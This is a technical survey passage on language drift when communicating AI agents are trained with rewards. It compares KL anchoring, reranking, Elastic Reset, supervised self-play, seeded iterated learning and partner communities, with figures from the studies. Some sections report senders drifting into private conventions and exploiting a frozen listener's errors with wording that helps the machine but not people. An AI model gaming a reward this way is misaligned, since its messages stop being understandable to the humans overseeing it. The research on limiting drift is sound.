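In both rerankers, the frozen captioner generates 20 candidate sentences from the target, and the reward trains only the component that selects one. The product-of-experts reranker combines the two pictures into one vector and scores each candidate by how well its words match that vector, ignoring word order. One version uses this score alone, and the other multiplies it by the captioner's probability for the sentence. This product has the same form as the KL optimum (a pretrained probability times the exponential of a learned score), restricted to the 20 candidates.

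The noisy-channel reranker instead contains a model of a listener. It compares each candidate caption with the target and the distractor, then converts the two similarities into the probability that a listener would pick the target. A caption that fits both pictures equally well gets 0.5. If the similarity is 2 for the target and 0 for the distractor, the caption gets 0.88. The reranker multiplies this probability by the captioner's, so captions that are both distinctive and natural score highest. This resembles the Rational Speech Act models of linguistics, in which speakers choose their words by imagining a listener, except that here the reward trains the imagined listener.

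Only the noisy-channel sender did significantly better with people than the captioner without a reward. It was also the only reward-trained sender that people understood better than its joint listener did (0.86 against 0.83). The product-of-experts sender was understood better by its partner than by people (0.92 against 0.81). The product-of-experts score can reward a sentence for any feature of the two pictures that helps the partner, while the noisy channel can reward a sentence only for fitting one picture better than the other. This difference may be why the noisy channel left less room for private conventions, although the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

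Freezing has a clear advantage over anchoring, since training a sender to choose among the captioner's sentences doesn't change how those sentences are written. But the comparison is not quite fair to the penalty. The fine-tuned sender was given only the target, because Lazaridou and colleagues found it hard to add a second picture to a captioner trained on one, while the rerankers were given both pictures. The fine-tuned sender could therefore learn which kinds of detail tend to help, but not how the target differed from the other picture. The rerankers also had a much smaller search, choosing one of 20 sentences, while the fine-tuned sender chose each word from a vocabulary of 2,685. An anchored sender with access to the distractor might have narrowed the gap, but nobody tried one in this game.

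Staying closer to the pretrained English did not make either sender easier for people to understand. Raising the weight of captioning practice from 0.1 to 1 improved the fluency score from −18.08 to −10.68, while human success went from 0.71 to 0.69. Including the captioner's probability in the product of experts had a similar but smaller effect. Differences of two or three percentage points in human success are within the noise of 400 judgements.

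When Lazaridou and colleagues replaced the anchored sender's training partner with the fixed listener, which had learned from distinctive human captions, the sender's success with people rose from 0.69 to 0.75. This is consistent with the formula having no term for the receiver. The noisy-channel sender's success hardly changed, at 0.87.

Reranking chooses among candidate sentences without improving them, so its results depend on the quality of the candidates. When the candidates were human captions, the product-of-experts reranker scored 0.93 with people, so much of the remaining room for improvement was in the captioner. Lazaridou and colleagues expect the method to do poorly with a general language model such as GPT-2, whose samples may be unrelated to the situation. Private conventions can also persist under reranking, as they did in the experiment with human captions.

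### Resets and moving anchors

Elastic Reset, a training method from 2023, changes the sender's parameters directly and leaves the reward unchanged. It keeps a copy of the initial model and a running average of the sender's parameters over recent steps. At regular intervals, it replaces the sender with the average, then resets the average to the initial model. As training continues, the average moves towards the sender again.

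The initial model therefore returns at every reset. If the average keeps 99% of its old value at each step and a reset comes every 100 steps, the initial parameters still make up 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the average that becomes the new sender. The developers report that the sender quickly recovers its task performance after a reset, and reaches a higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps. They claim the best results on a small translation benchmark with a pivot language, the type of game that Lee and colleagues devised. The method also outperformed all their baselines at writing film reviews with positive sentiment, and improved a question-answering chatbot with 7 billion parameters.

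Resetting the anchor has the opposite effect. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the KL penalty increasingly dominated training as a language model moved away from its starting point, until the updates became very small. It therefore periodically replaces the anchor with a recent copy of the trained model, after which the penalty no longer applies to the drift up to that copy. If the rewards stay the same and training reaches the optimum in every round, the exponential factors multiply, so *k* rounds produce the same model as a single fixed anchor of strength β/*k*. With β at 0.5, "punk" has a probability of 2.7% after one round, 60% after five and 99.6% after ten.

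Zhang and Ba, in *EMA Policy Gradient*, replace the fixed anchor with a moving average of the trained model, so the anchor gradually follows the model. Both kinds of moving anchor limit how fast a model changes but not how far it eventually moves. That may suit a developer who wants better reasoning, but it gives up the protection a fixed anchor provides for the English.

### Do training recipes of 2025 and 2026 keep the penalty?

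The training recipes differ, but most build on GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which draws several answers to the same question and makes the above-average ones more probable. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the original version, in DeepSeekMath, penalised divergence from a reference model, such as the one produced by supervised training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also includes this penalty in its account of how DeepSeek trained R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers.

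These systems estimate the penalty from the words the model happens to draw. With ρ as the anchor's probability for a word divided by the trained model's, *iGRPO* (2026) uses the estimate

$$\hat{D} = \rho - \log\rho - 1$$

The divergence from the pretrained model can be estimated from a single sampled word as ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ is the word's probability under the pretrained model divided by its probability under the fine-tuned model. This estimate is never negative, and it is right on average because ρ averages 1 over the fine-tuned model's own draws, so ρ − 1 averages zero. If "punk" has risen from 1% to 60% and "child" has fallen from 99% to 40%, the estimate is 3.11 for each "punk" and 0.57 for each "child". The average, weighted by how often each word is drawn, is 2.09, which is the exact divergence.

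*DAPO* (2025), a widely copied open recipe, drops the penalty because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a medical model, sets the penalty's weight β to zero for the same reason and adds that a second copy of the model uses substantial computing resources. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops the penalty because the trained model and its reference did not both fit in the memory of two graphics processors. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) suggests that the penalty belongs in training on human feedback, where a learned reward model is reliable only near the text it has seen, a limit that does not apply to a program that checks answers.

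That last argument holds for the answer but not for the wording, which such a program does not score. The claim that models diverge anyway has a similar weakness, because a penalty can reduce divergence without preventing it.

Other recipes keep the penalty, mostly for stability. *Logic-RL* (2025), which trains on logic puzzles, and *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) both include it. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without it, and that a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. At that strength, the optimum is almost the same as with no penalty. In the "punk" example, the factor on the odds would be e⁵⁰⁰⁰. A penalty this small can stabilize training, but it can't be what keeps the model's language from drifting at the end.

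In *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO also collapsed when the researchers removed the penalty from a task with rare rewards. But those models were trained from scratch, and the penalty measured the distance from the model's own recent snapshot. A penalty with the same name can therefore limit the size of each update without involving any pretrained language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) combines the penalty with anchor resets to move a model's reasoning into another language step by step. Performance fell substantially without both.

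A few recipes do keep the penalty to protect what the model learned earlier. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, uses a β of 0.1 and a frozen reference "to preserve base capabilities". *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a paper on a model for catalytic materials, lists "language degradation" among the problems the penalty should prevent.

*APO* (2025) compared training with and without the penalty on models that reason about images. Without it, the model did better at most training steps on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images. With it, the model did consistently better on general benchmarks, which *APO* attributes to less forgetting. This is the trade-off in the formula between task score and pretrained abilities. But benchmark scores measure whether answers are right, so they don't show how much of the model's ordinary English the penalty preserved.

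## Does returning to supervised learning during self-play stop the drift?

KL anchoring keeps a sender close to a frozen copy of itself. Developers who still have the human examples used to train that copy can also train the agents on those examples during self-play. The Facebook team gave its negotiator one supervised update after every four reinforcement learning updates. Seeded iterated learning, which Lu and colleagues proposed, returns to supervised learning without human examples. Every few thousand steps, the sender stops playing and learns to imitate messages written by a copy of itself.

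### Human examples in the loss

To reduce the human data needed, Gupta, Lowe and colleagues (2019), in *Seeded self-play for language learning*, trained a sender and a receiver on a small set of example messages, then alternated between self-play and imitating those examples. Their learner needed 150 examples to pick up a new artificial language from scratch, 60 if it had first practised with agents speaking hand-written codes, and 20 if it had practised with agents trained by seeded self-play. They describe these results as preliminary.

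Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interaction Between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, kept the abbreviation S2P but renamed the method supervised self-play. The name covers any training that mixes self-play updates with supervised updates on expert examples. In the version that Lu and colleagues tested on the translation game, both kinds of update happen at every step, and the agents minimise a weighted sum:

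$$\mathcal{L}^{S2P} = \mathcal{L}^{INT} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}^{CE}$$

The interactive loss 𝓛ᴵᴺᵀ is high when the pair does badly at the game. The supervised loss 𝓛ᶜᴱ, weighted by α, is high when an agent gives a low probability to what people wrote. The sender therefore practises French-to-English translation on the talks from its pretraining while it plays the game with picture captions. The receiver does the same with English-to-German translation.

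Lu and colleagues point out that lowering the supervised loss also lowers the KL divergence from the human data to the model. Sullivan and Koller define drift using this direction of the divergence, so supervised practice should protect the sender's range of expression better than KL anchoring does.

The weight α limits how far the supervised loss can rise. The interactive loss is never negative, so as long as the weighted sum ends no higher than it started,

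$$\mathcal{L}^{CE}_{end} \le \mathcal{L}^{CE}_{start} + \frac{\mathcal{L}^{INT}_{start}}{\alpha}$$

The supervised loss can rise by at most a fifth of the initial interactive loss when α is 5, but by up to ten times that loss when α is 0.1. This limit applies only to the text in the supervised loss, so a sender whose supervised data comes from talks could keep translating talks well while its English for captions drifts.

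### Human examples first, and throughout

Lowe and colleagues compared different orders of training in two games. In the first, the sender described an object with six properties, each with ten possible values, using an artificial language with one word per value, and the receiver had to reconstruct the object. In the second, the receiver had to use a description to pick one of ten photographs, and the expert examples were English captions. The researchers then tested the receiver with an expert speaking the target language.

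For a given number of examples, the receivers did best when training used all of them before any self-play. This goes against a common plan in research on invented codes of letting agents develop a code first and then teaching them to translate it into human language. Lowe and colleagues give three reasons. Agents that start with no language often fail to develop a code at all. The codes they do develop usually differ a lot from human language. And a few examples of the target language don't correct a code that has already formed.

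They illustrated the last point with one property, ten values and ten words. An agent that has learned four of the words from examples can use self-play to fill in the rest. Using two words for the same value would lose reward, so the remaining six words spread over the remaining six values. An agent that starts with self-play settles on one of 10! (about 3.6 million) perfect codes. Learning four words from examples then corrects those four but leaves the others unchanged, so two words can end up with the same meaning, which stops the code from solving the task.

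But self-play alone can't complete the language correctly in this case. The six unknown words can match the six remaining values in 720 ways, all with the same reward, and only one is the target language. Human examples narrow the choice of codes, but all possible matchings of the words they don't cover still earn the same reward.

Supervised examples at the start are not enough in harder games. In the photograph game, agents that finished all their supervised learning before switching to self-play did much worse than agents that kept alternating between the two. The alternating agents' score with the target language usually fell after each round of self-play and rose after the next supervised round, ending higher than before. Lowe and colleagues explain this as a search for a language that both fits the examples and earns a high reward. Far fewer languages meet both conditions than meet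 only one.

*Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition* (2020) reached a similar conclusion with a small fixed set of examples. When the supervised loss continued, most of the learning happened during self-play, but without it no amount of self-play produced good agents, even in the role they had learned from the examples.

Lowe and colleagues found that freezing the sender during self-play helped slightly in the photograph game. The alternating schedules differed only slightly, though, and they doubt that the same ranking would hold in other settings. They tested how well the receivers understood the target language, so their results are less informative about how the senders' own messages drifted.

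### What a learner keeps from a few examples

Seeded iterated learning comes from research on how human languages acquired their structure. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, defines iterated learning as learning a behaviour by observing someone who learned it in the same way. Children learn a language from adults who learned it as children, and each child hears only a small sample of it. Kirby calls this limit a bottleneck. An arbitrary name survives only if the next learner hears it, but a rule can survive even if the learner doesn't hear every case, because they can apply it to new ones. For example, someone who knows "cyan" and "pentagon" can understand "cyan pentagon" without having heard the phrase.

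In computer simulations, chains of such learners turned random codes into regular ones. Up to a point, the fewer examples each learner saw, the faster this happened. Kirby reviews a mathematical model of how the regularity arises. Each learner combines the examples with its own preference, and over many generations even a very weak preference for regular languages can produce a population that speaks almost only regular ones.

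In experiments with people, invented languages passed on through learning alone became easy to learn but too simple to be useful. Each participant learned names for half of 27 scenes, which combined three shapes, three colours and three movements, and then had to name all 27. Those answers became the language for the next participant. After ten generations, some languages had as few as two words left. When pairs of participants instead learned the language and used it to identify scenes for each other, the languages developed separate parts for shape and texture. When the same pair played throughout, with no new learners, the language barely changed from its random starting point and stayed irregular.

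Seeded iterated learning trains the sender both by playing the game, which rewards messages that tell situations apart, and by imitation, which favours messages that are easy to learn. Regular messages are easier to learn, but a newly initialised network might learn some regularity that no human language has. Lu and colleagues cite mathematical work in which iterated learning ends at a distribution that depends on the learners' biases and not on the starting language. They therefore start each learner from a network already trained on English, which is why they call the method seeded.

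### The algorithm

The method begins with a pretrained sender and receiver, which Lu and colleagues call the students. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Copy both students. The copies become the teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task reward for *k*₁ steps.
3. Have the teacher sender write a message for each of many situations, always choosing its most probable next word.
4. Train the student sender to imitate those messages for *k*₂ steps.
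5. Freeze the student sender and train the student receiver on the task for *k*₂′ steps, so that it learns to read the new messages.

The students then start the next cycle. In the translation game, *k*₁ was 4,000, *k*₂ was 200 and *k*₂′ was 300. The student sender never trains on the task reward, so anything it learns about the game comes from the teacher's messages. It also never sees its human examples again.

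Lu and colleagues tried restarting each student from the original pretrained model, which would better protect its English, but the task score soon stopped rising. Continuing from the previous cycle's student preserves its progress at the game.

### Why imitation stops early

The method depends on the student sender learning some of the teacher's changes and missing others. If the student copied the teacher perfectly, it would inherit all of the teacher's drift, and the cycles would amount to ordinary training on the task reward with extra practice for the receiver. The student needs few steps to learn changes that appear in many messages and fit what it already knows, and more steps to learn odd or inconsistent ones. Kirby's learners see few examples, but neural networks can memorise examples without finding the rule behind them, so Lu and colleagues limit the number of training steps instead.

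Labeling each picture with the teacher's most probable word also filters out some drift. Suppose that after training on the task, a teacher writes "child" 60% of the time and "punk" 40% of the time for the same picture. The student sees only "child" and moves back towards it. If the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities, it would also learn to write "punk" 40% of the time, and the next teacher would start from there. But once "punk" becomes the teacher's most probable word, every label says "punk" and reinforces the drift. The teacher's training on the task must therefore be short enough that most of its most probable words still match English usage.

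Lu and colleagues tested these ideas in the toy game, which has 3,125 objects with five properties of five values each. Performance was best with a middle value of *k*₁. With too little training on the task, imitation constantly interrupted learning, and with too much, the teacher had already drifted before the student imitated it. Too short an imitation phase also hurt, because the student learned little from the teacher. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, a very long phase did no harm as long as the student learned only from the teacher's chosen words. When the student instead learned to match the teacher's full probabilities, the language score fell as imitation grew longer.

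One of the drawing experiments Kirby describes shows a similar effect in people. Participants who copied a drawing from memory passed on simpler and simpler versions, while those who could keep looking at the original passed on drawings as complex as the first.

### Results in the toy game and in translation

The toy game had little human data by design. The agents learned from ten objects labelled with correct messages, played the game with 30 other objects, and were tested on the remaining 3,085. With more than ten labelled objects, the agents solved the game in the target language, so there was no drift to study.

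All the methods reached perfect task scores on the 30 training objects, so they differed only on new objects. Training on the task reward alone and supervised self-play both raised the language score from about 65%, but in both cases it stayed below the task score. Seeded iterated learning had the highest task and language scores. Supervised self-play's language score became unstable towards the end, perhaps because the agents overfitted the ten labelled objects.

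The same comparison in the translation game covers two agents with better English and a more realistic vocabulary. Each row is the average of five runs at the point in training where the German was best.

| Training | German BLEU (task) | English BLEU | Unlikelihood of the English (lower is better) | Image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Task reward alone | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
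| Supervised self-play, α = 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

Lu and colleagues write that training on the task reward alone gained 11.32 points of German BLEU and lost 10.2 points of English BLEU, but in their table the English loss is 14.9 points. By either figure, seeded iterated learning did better, gaining 12.6 points of German BLEU while the English score did not change.

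The paper describes supervised self-play as a trade-off in which a low α favours German and a high α favours English. The table only partly supports this. Raising α from 0.1 to 1 barely lowered the German score and recovered more than ten points in English. The German score fell clearly only when α rose to 5. At α = 1, supervised self-play came within one point of seeded iterated learning in German and scored slightly higher in English.

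Sullivan and Koller prove that a cap on drift also caps the reward, but they note that the proof doesn't show how steep the trade-off is for a particular task. In the translation game, the sender started with poor English for captions, so better English could also help the receiver, and both scores rose together for a while.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether imitation removes drift. In most cycles, a separate language model assigned the student's English a higher probability than its teacher's. They then stopped the cycles after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued training on the task reward alone. In each case, the language score soon dropped sharply while the task score kept rising. The agents hadn't acquired lasting resistance to drift, because the reward hadn't changed.

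The improvement in fluency may partly reflect a more caption-like style, because the language model that scored the English was trained on image captions. Seeded iterated learning did not improve image retrieval, the test of meaning, whereas supervised self-play raised it by almost two points.

The human judges preferred the messages from both methods to the pretrained sender's in 60% of comparisons when they could see the French, but chance could explain that difference. When they saw only the English, they slightly preferred the pretrained sender's messages. Lu and colleagues suggest that the pretrained sender wrote grammatical sentences that translated the French less well.

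No method handled rare words well. The agents build uncommon words from smaller pieces, and training on the task reward alone produced non-words such as "cfighting" and "acacgame". Seeded iterated learning still produced some non-words. For a man cooking burgers on a black grill, its sender wrote "a man doing the datadon a black barbecue". Supervised self-play produced "a man doing the kind on a black barbecue", which uses only real words but also omits the burgers. The pretrained sender had not known how to translate "cooking burgers" either, so imitation had no good wording to preserve.

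### The late collapse of supervised self-play

In a follow-up, Lu and colleagues trained the agents for longer and found a fault in each method. The English score of supervised self-play collapsed suddenly after about 150,000 steps, reproducibly across runs. Raising α delayed the collapse, and perhaps prevented it at the highest settings, but lowered the task score. Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but its sender gave human translations a much lower probability than the supervised self-play sender did.

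Lu and colleagues attribute this weakness to the lack of human examples after pretraining. Labelling with only the most probable words may also contribute, since each cycle then teaches the student only one wording for each French sentence, though people use several.

To investigate the collapse, they compared the directions in which the two losses pushed the sender's parameters. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training steps the opposite way. If *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the interactive loss and *g*ₛ that of the supervised loss, the cosine of the angle φ between them is 1 when both losses call for the same change, 0 when the changes are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. After a small step of size η that reduces the weighted sum, the supervised loss changes by roughly

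$$\Delta \mathcal{L}^{CE} \approx -\eta\,|g_s|\left(|g_i|\cos\varphi + \alpha\,|g_s|\right)$$

The supervised loss falls as long as the expression in brackets is positive, and rises when the cosine is below −α|*g*ₛ|/|*g*ᵢ|. With α at 0.5, the loss rises when the cosine is below −0.5 if the two gradients have the same length, and below −0.05 if the interactive gradient is ten times as long. With a larger α, the gradients can therefore conflict more before the supervised loss rises, which fits the finding that a larger α delays the collapse.

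With α at 0.5, the cosine between the two losses' gradients stayed near zero early in training, so the losses barely interfered. It began to turn negative when the English score collapsed. Lu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the difference in text, since the supervised loss uses talks and the interactive loss uses captions, but they call the exact mechanism unclear. The conflict could also be a result of the drift. Once the sender has moved away from English, the supervised loss pulls it back while the reward for its new code pulls it further away.

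Supervised seeded iterated learning combines the two methods by training the teacher on the weighted sum of losses and the student only by imitation. The teacher's messages stay closer to human English because it also trains on human examples, and the student never trains on both losses at once. In the translation game, the combined method matched the task scores of the other two, did not collapse and ended with the highest English BLEU. The cosine did not turn negative either. Its sender gave human translations a higher probability than the sender from seeded iterated learning did, but a lower one than the sender from supervised self-play.

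A simpler combination adds some of the original human examples to the teacher's messages before the student imitates them. Its results depended heavily on the proportion of human examples, and even the best setting did not match the combined method. Lu and colleagues suggest that mixing two kinds of text makes it harder for the student to find regularities. For 200,000 steps, the combined method and supervised self-play each took 24 hours, seeded iterated learning took 18, and training on the reward alone took 17.

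### Later tests

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, repeated the translation game with larger networks (six-layer Transformers) and trained the sender with REINFORCE instead of the Gumbel method. They ran each method five times for 50,000 updates.

| Training | German BLEU (task) | English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Sender frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
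| Task reward alone | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Supervised self-play | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Seeded iterated learning did worse than training on the task reward alone on both scores, and its German was worse than that of a pair whose sender never changed. Its English score also varied far more between runs than any other method's, with a standard error of 4.4 points. Noukhovitch and colleagues tuned it extensively and wrote to its original authors for advice. Two of them, Florian Strub and Aaron Courville, also worked on the new paper, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the results. The networks, the learning method and the quality of the pretrained English all differed from those in the earlier experiment, and the comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

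Supervised self-play did better, keeping almost all of the English while scoring one point lower in German than training on the reward alone. But in the earlier experiments it collapsed after 150,000 steps, and these runs were a third as long, so they can't show whether Transformers avoid this collapse.

Compute is another obstacle for larger models. Noukhovitch and colleagues note that supervised self-play requires developers to keep the pretraining data and continue training on it, which takes more compute as models grow, and that seeded iterated learning needs a long imitation phase. Elastic Reset avoids both requirements, and in their larger experiments they compared it mainly with a KL penalty.

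Researchers have tried iterated learning on large language models for other purposes. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, for ten generations, each on text written by the previous one. Each generation restarted from the same base model, as in the version that stalled the task score for Lu and colleagues. The experiment had no task reward, so it tests how text changes under repeated imitation but not whether imitation can limit the drift that a reward causes.

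*Searching for Structure* (2024) had language models learn and use artificial languages and pass them on to new learners. Iterated learning made the vocabularies easier to learn, but it also reinforced patterns that human languages don't have. When an agent mistakenly gave two things the same name, it became more likely to use that name in its next messages, which could start a loop that reduced the vocabulary to very few names. Kirby's participants lost words in a similar way when they only had to learn a language, not use it. Imitation therefore preserves English only as far as the model's own preferences match those of English speakers.

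## Does it help to change the partners or the number of tasks?

Fluency rewards, KL anchors and human examples all act directly on the sender's words. Researchers have also tried changing the agents' partners or tasks instead. The sender can be trained with a receiver that doesn't learn, with several partners in turn, or with a receiver that also works with other senders on other tasks. A private meaning brings no reward until a partner adopts it, and these arrangements make adoption harder.

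### A receiver that does not learn

If the listener in the two-button game never changes and follows English more than half the time, the sender ends up speaking perfect English. Lazaridou and colleagues tried a listener of this kind in their picture game. They trained it on distinctive human captions, froze it, and retrained four of their senders with its choices as the reward. The table compares these senders with the same kinds of sender trained with a listener that was also learning.

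| Sender | People, after training with a learning listener | People, after training with the fixed listener | Fixed listener, after training with a learning listener | Fixed listener, after training with the fixed listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward fine-tuning, KL penalty | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Reward plus captioning practice, weight 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Frozen captioner, product of experts | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
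| Frozen captioner, noisy channel | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

People understood the anchored sender and the product-of-experts reranker better after this change. If each figure is again based on 400 judgements, both gains are just under two standard errors. The anchored sender still scored below the 0.78 of the captioning model it started from.

A frozen listener cannot learn that "Mike has a hat" means the darker picture, but the reward still encourages the sender to exploit the listener's mistakes. The frozen listener misreads some plain English. Given a random human caption, it picked the right picture 72% of the time, compared with 81% for people. It may also respond usefully to wording that tells people nothing. Some of what senders learned by training with it worked only on that listener. The product-of-experts sender gained 12 points with the listener but only 5 with people, and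 the sender with captioning practice gained 9 points with the listener but lost 3 with people.

Freezing one agent leaves more room for drift in a conversation, where the other agent also has to interpret the replies. In *Dialog without Dialog Data* (Cogswell, Lu and colleagues, 2020), a questioner tried to identify a hidden picture in a set by asking an answerer about it. The answerer had learned separately to answer questions about images and stayed frozen. With nine pictures and nine questions, a conventionally built questioner guessed right 78% of the time after reward fine-tuning, compared with 18% for a questioner with no fine-tuning. But its questions had a perplexity of 40.66 under a language model trained on human questions, compared with 2.72 for the questioner with no fine-tuning. When people gave the answers, the conventional questioner found the picture 45% of the time, while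 a version designed to resist drift found it 69% of the time.

Cogswell and colleagues suggest that the answerer's errors limited which questions were worth asking, and that its answers could carry information people would not see. The part of the questioner that turned answers into guesses also kept learning. For example, if a garbled question happens to make the answerer reply "yes" to pictures with a lot of green, the questioner can learn to ask it and to interpret "yes" as "green" without any change in the answerer.

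In the drift-resistant version, the reward could change what the questioner asked about, but the part that put the question into words stayed frozen. This version was somewhat less accurate with the machine answerer, at 53% on the same nine-picture task. According to Cogswell and colleagues, freezing that part played only a minor role, and the way they had pretrained it mattered more.

A fixed receiver therefore protects English only if it understands messages much as people do, including messages unlike those it learned from. It also can't improve at the task. In Lee and colleagues' translation game, most of the gain in German came from training the receiver alone, so fixing the receiver would lose that gain.

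### Several partners

Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, started from the idea that people keep to a common language because they have to talk to many others. They tested the idea with the image-guessing game of Das and colleagues. The answerer sees a picture. The questioner sees only its caption, asks ten questions, and after each answer predicts the numbers that a vision network computes from the picture. The reward is how much the prediction improves.

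Agarwal and colleagues compared a single pair of agents with two small communities, one with a questioner and three answerers, the other with three questioners and an answerer. The three started as copies of the same pretrained agent. For each batch of pictures, the program picked one of them at random, and both agents in the conversation learned from it. In every setup, the agents first learned from human dialogues, and then reward gradually replaced the human examples. The number of rounds trained on human examples fell from nine of the ten in each dialogue to none over ten passes through the data.

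Sixty-one people judged the language by ranking four systems' dialogues on 102 pictures from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The table gives the average ranks.

| Quality judged | Human examples only | One questioner, one answerer | One questioner, three answerers | Three questioners, one answerer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of questions | 1.97 | 3.57 | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| Grammar of questions | 2.16 | 3.67 | 2.24 | 1.91 |
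| Relevance of answers | 2.09 | 3.77 | 2.28 | 1.84 |
| Grammar of answers | 2.20 | 3.75 | 2.05 | 1.98 |

The single pair nearly always came last, and the communities did about as well as the agents trained only on human examples. Ranks don't show how bad the last system was, but an automatic test gives some idea. The answerer ranked 100 candidate answers, one of which a person had given, and the score was the average of 1 divided by that answer's rank. This score fell from 0.610 to 0.459 for the single pair, but only to 0.601 and 0.590 for the communities. The human answer was in the top ten in 72.3% to 72.7% of cases for all four systems, so by this measure even the single pair showed almost no damage.

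The communities did no worse at the game itself. All three reward-trained systems held steady over the ten rounds, while the system trained only on human examples got worse with each round. But none of the reward-trained systems improved its guess as the conversation went on, so the agents may have had little to gain from a private code in this game.

Training time was equal in all set-ups, so each member of a group of three probably took part in only a third of the dialogues and had less chance to drift. This can't explain the whole effect, because the agent facing the group took part in all of them. When one answerer trained with three questioners, people still ranked its answers slightly above those of the agent trained only on human examples.

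In the two-button game, slower learning alone is not always enough for English to win. Three receivers that start alike and take turns with one sender behave exactly like a single receiver that learns a third as fast. English then wins if √3 (*r*₀ − ½) is greater than ½ − *s*₀. With a sender that starts at 0.3 and receivers that start at 0.6, the left side is 0.17 and the right side 0.2, so the group still ends up with the swapped code, which also earns the full reward once everyone has adopted it. The group would need five receivers to reach English. Giving the receivers different starting points matters in this model only if it changes their average.

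Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, make a similar objection to fixed communities, arguing that with enough training the members adapt to each other until their initial differences disappear. Their community therefore grows during training. At each stage, a general-purpose sender and receiver learn to work with all the agents stored so far. The newest ordinary agents then train with these two and with human examples, and join the store.

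Researchers compared fixed and changing communities of agents in a game where the receiver had to find one photograph among ten, with 5,000 human captions available for training. The pretrained sender's captions scored 24.2 BLEU. Supervised self-play raised this to 26.1 with a single pair and 25.4 with a fixed community, so the fixed community was no better than the pair. A community whose members were periodically reset to the pretrained agents reached 28.4, and a growing community reached 29.3. Agents from the growing community also did best with human partners. They performed almost as well with agents from separate training runs as with their own partners, whereas agents from the fixed community did well mainly with their own partners.

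All of these methods kept training on human captions, and all of them ended with a higher BLEU score than the pretrained sender. The experiment therefore supports combining varied partners with human captions, but it doesn't show that varied partners would stop drift without those captions. BLEU scores also didn't reflect some of the damage, such as a caption from the community with resets that described a boy "sitting bed and bed and bed".

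### Several tasks with one receiver

Jacob and colleagues change the number of tasks instead. They add a second task to the two-button game, with the buttons reversed, so that a triangle now calls for blue and a square for red. Each task has its own sender, and both senders talk to the same receiver. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the probabilities that the first and second sender write "push red" for a triangle, and likewise "push blue" for a square. A sender that speaks English does this always in the first task and never in the second. As before, *r* is the probability that the receiver pushes the button the message names. The average reward over both tasks is

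$$J = \tfrac14\big[s_1 r + (1-s_1)(1-r) + s_2(1-r) + (1-s_2)\,r\big]$$

and training changes the three numbers at the rates

$$\frac{ds_1}{dt} = \tfrac12\left(r-\tfrac12\right) \qquad \frac{ds_2}{dt} = -\tfrac12\left(r-\tfrac12\right) \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = \tfrac12\,(s_1-s_2)$$

Suppose the two senders start alike, as copies of one model would. Then *s*₁ − *s*₂ is zero and the receiver stays where it is at first, because anything it gained in one task by reading a message differently it would lose in the other. The senders do move. If the receiver follows English more than half the time, English pays in both tasks, so *s*₁ rises and *s*₂ falls. Their difference then pushes *r* up, which makes English pay even more. Solving the three equations together gives

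$$r(t) = \tfrac12 + \left(r_0-\tfrac12\right)\cosh\!\left(\tfrac{t}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Cosh starts at 1 and only grows, so a receiver that starts above ½ moves to 1. The senders' starting value does not appear in the formula. A probability that reaches 0 or 1 stops there, but the other two keep moving in the same direction, so the outcome is the same, as Proposition 2 states.

The table shows the receiver that starts at 0.6, now with two senders that both start at 0.3. With the first sender alone, this receiver had lost all its English by time 2.33.

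| Time | First sender names the right button | Second sender names the right button | Receiver follows English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 3.04 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 4.66 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row shows how much the proposition depends on its assumption. The tasks are opposites, so the habit that makes the first sender wrong 70% of the time makes the second sender right 70% of the time. Averaged over the two senders, the receiver gets English exactly half the time, no matter how poor either sender is.

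If both senders instead named the right button only 30% of the time, *s*₁ would start at 0.3 and *s*₂ at 0.7, and the receiver would drift to the swapped code. For two senders that each name the right button with probability *q*, the agents settle on English only if *r*₀ − ½ is greater than √2 (½ − *q*). This is stricter than the condition for one task, because the receiver learns from both tasks while each sender learns from one. Sharing a receiver helps in this game because the senders' errors cancel out, but two senders that misunderstood English in the same way would reinforce the error.

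### The strategy game

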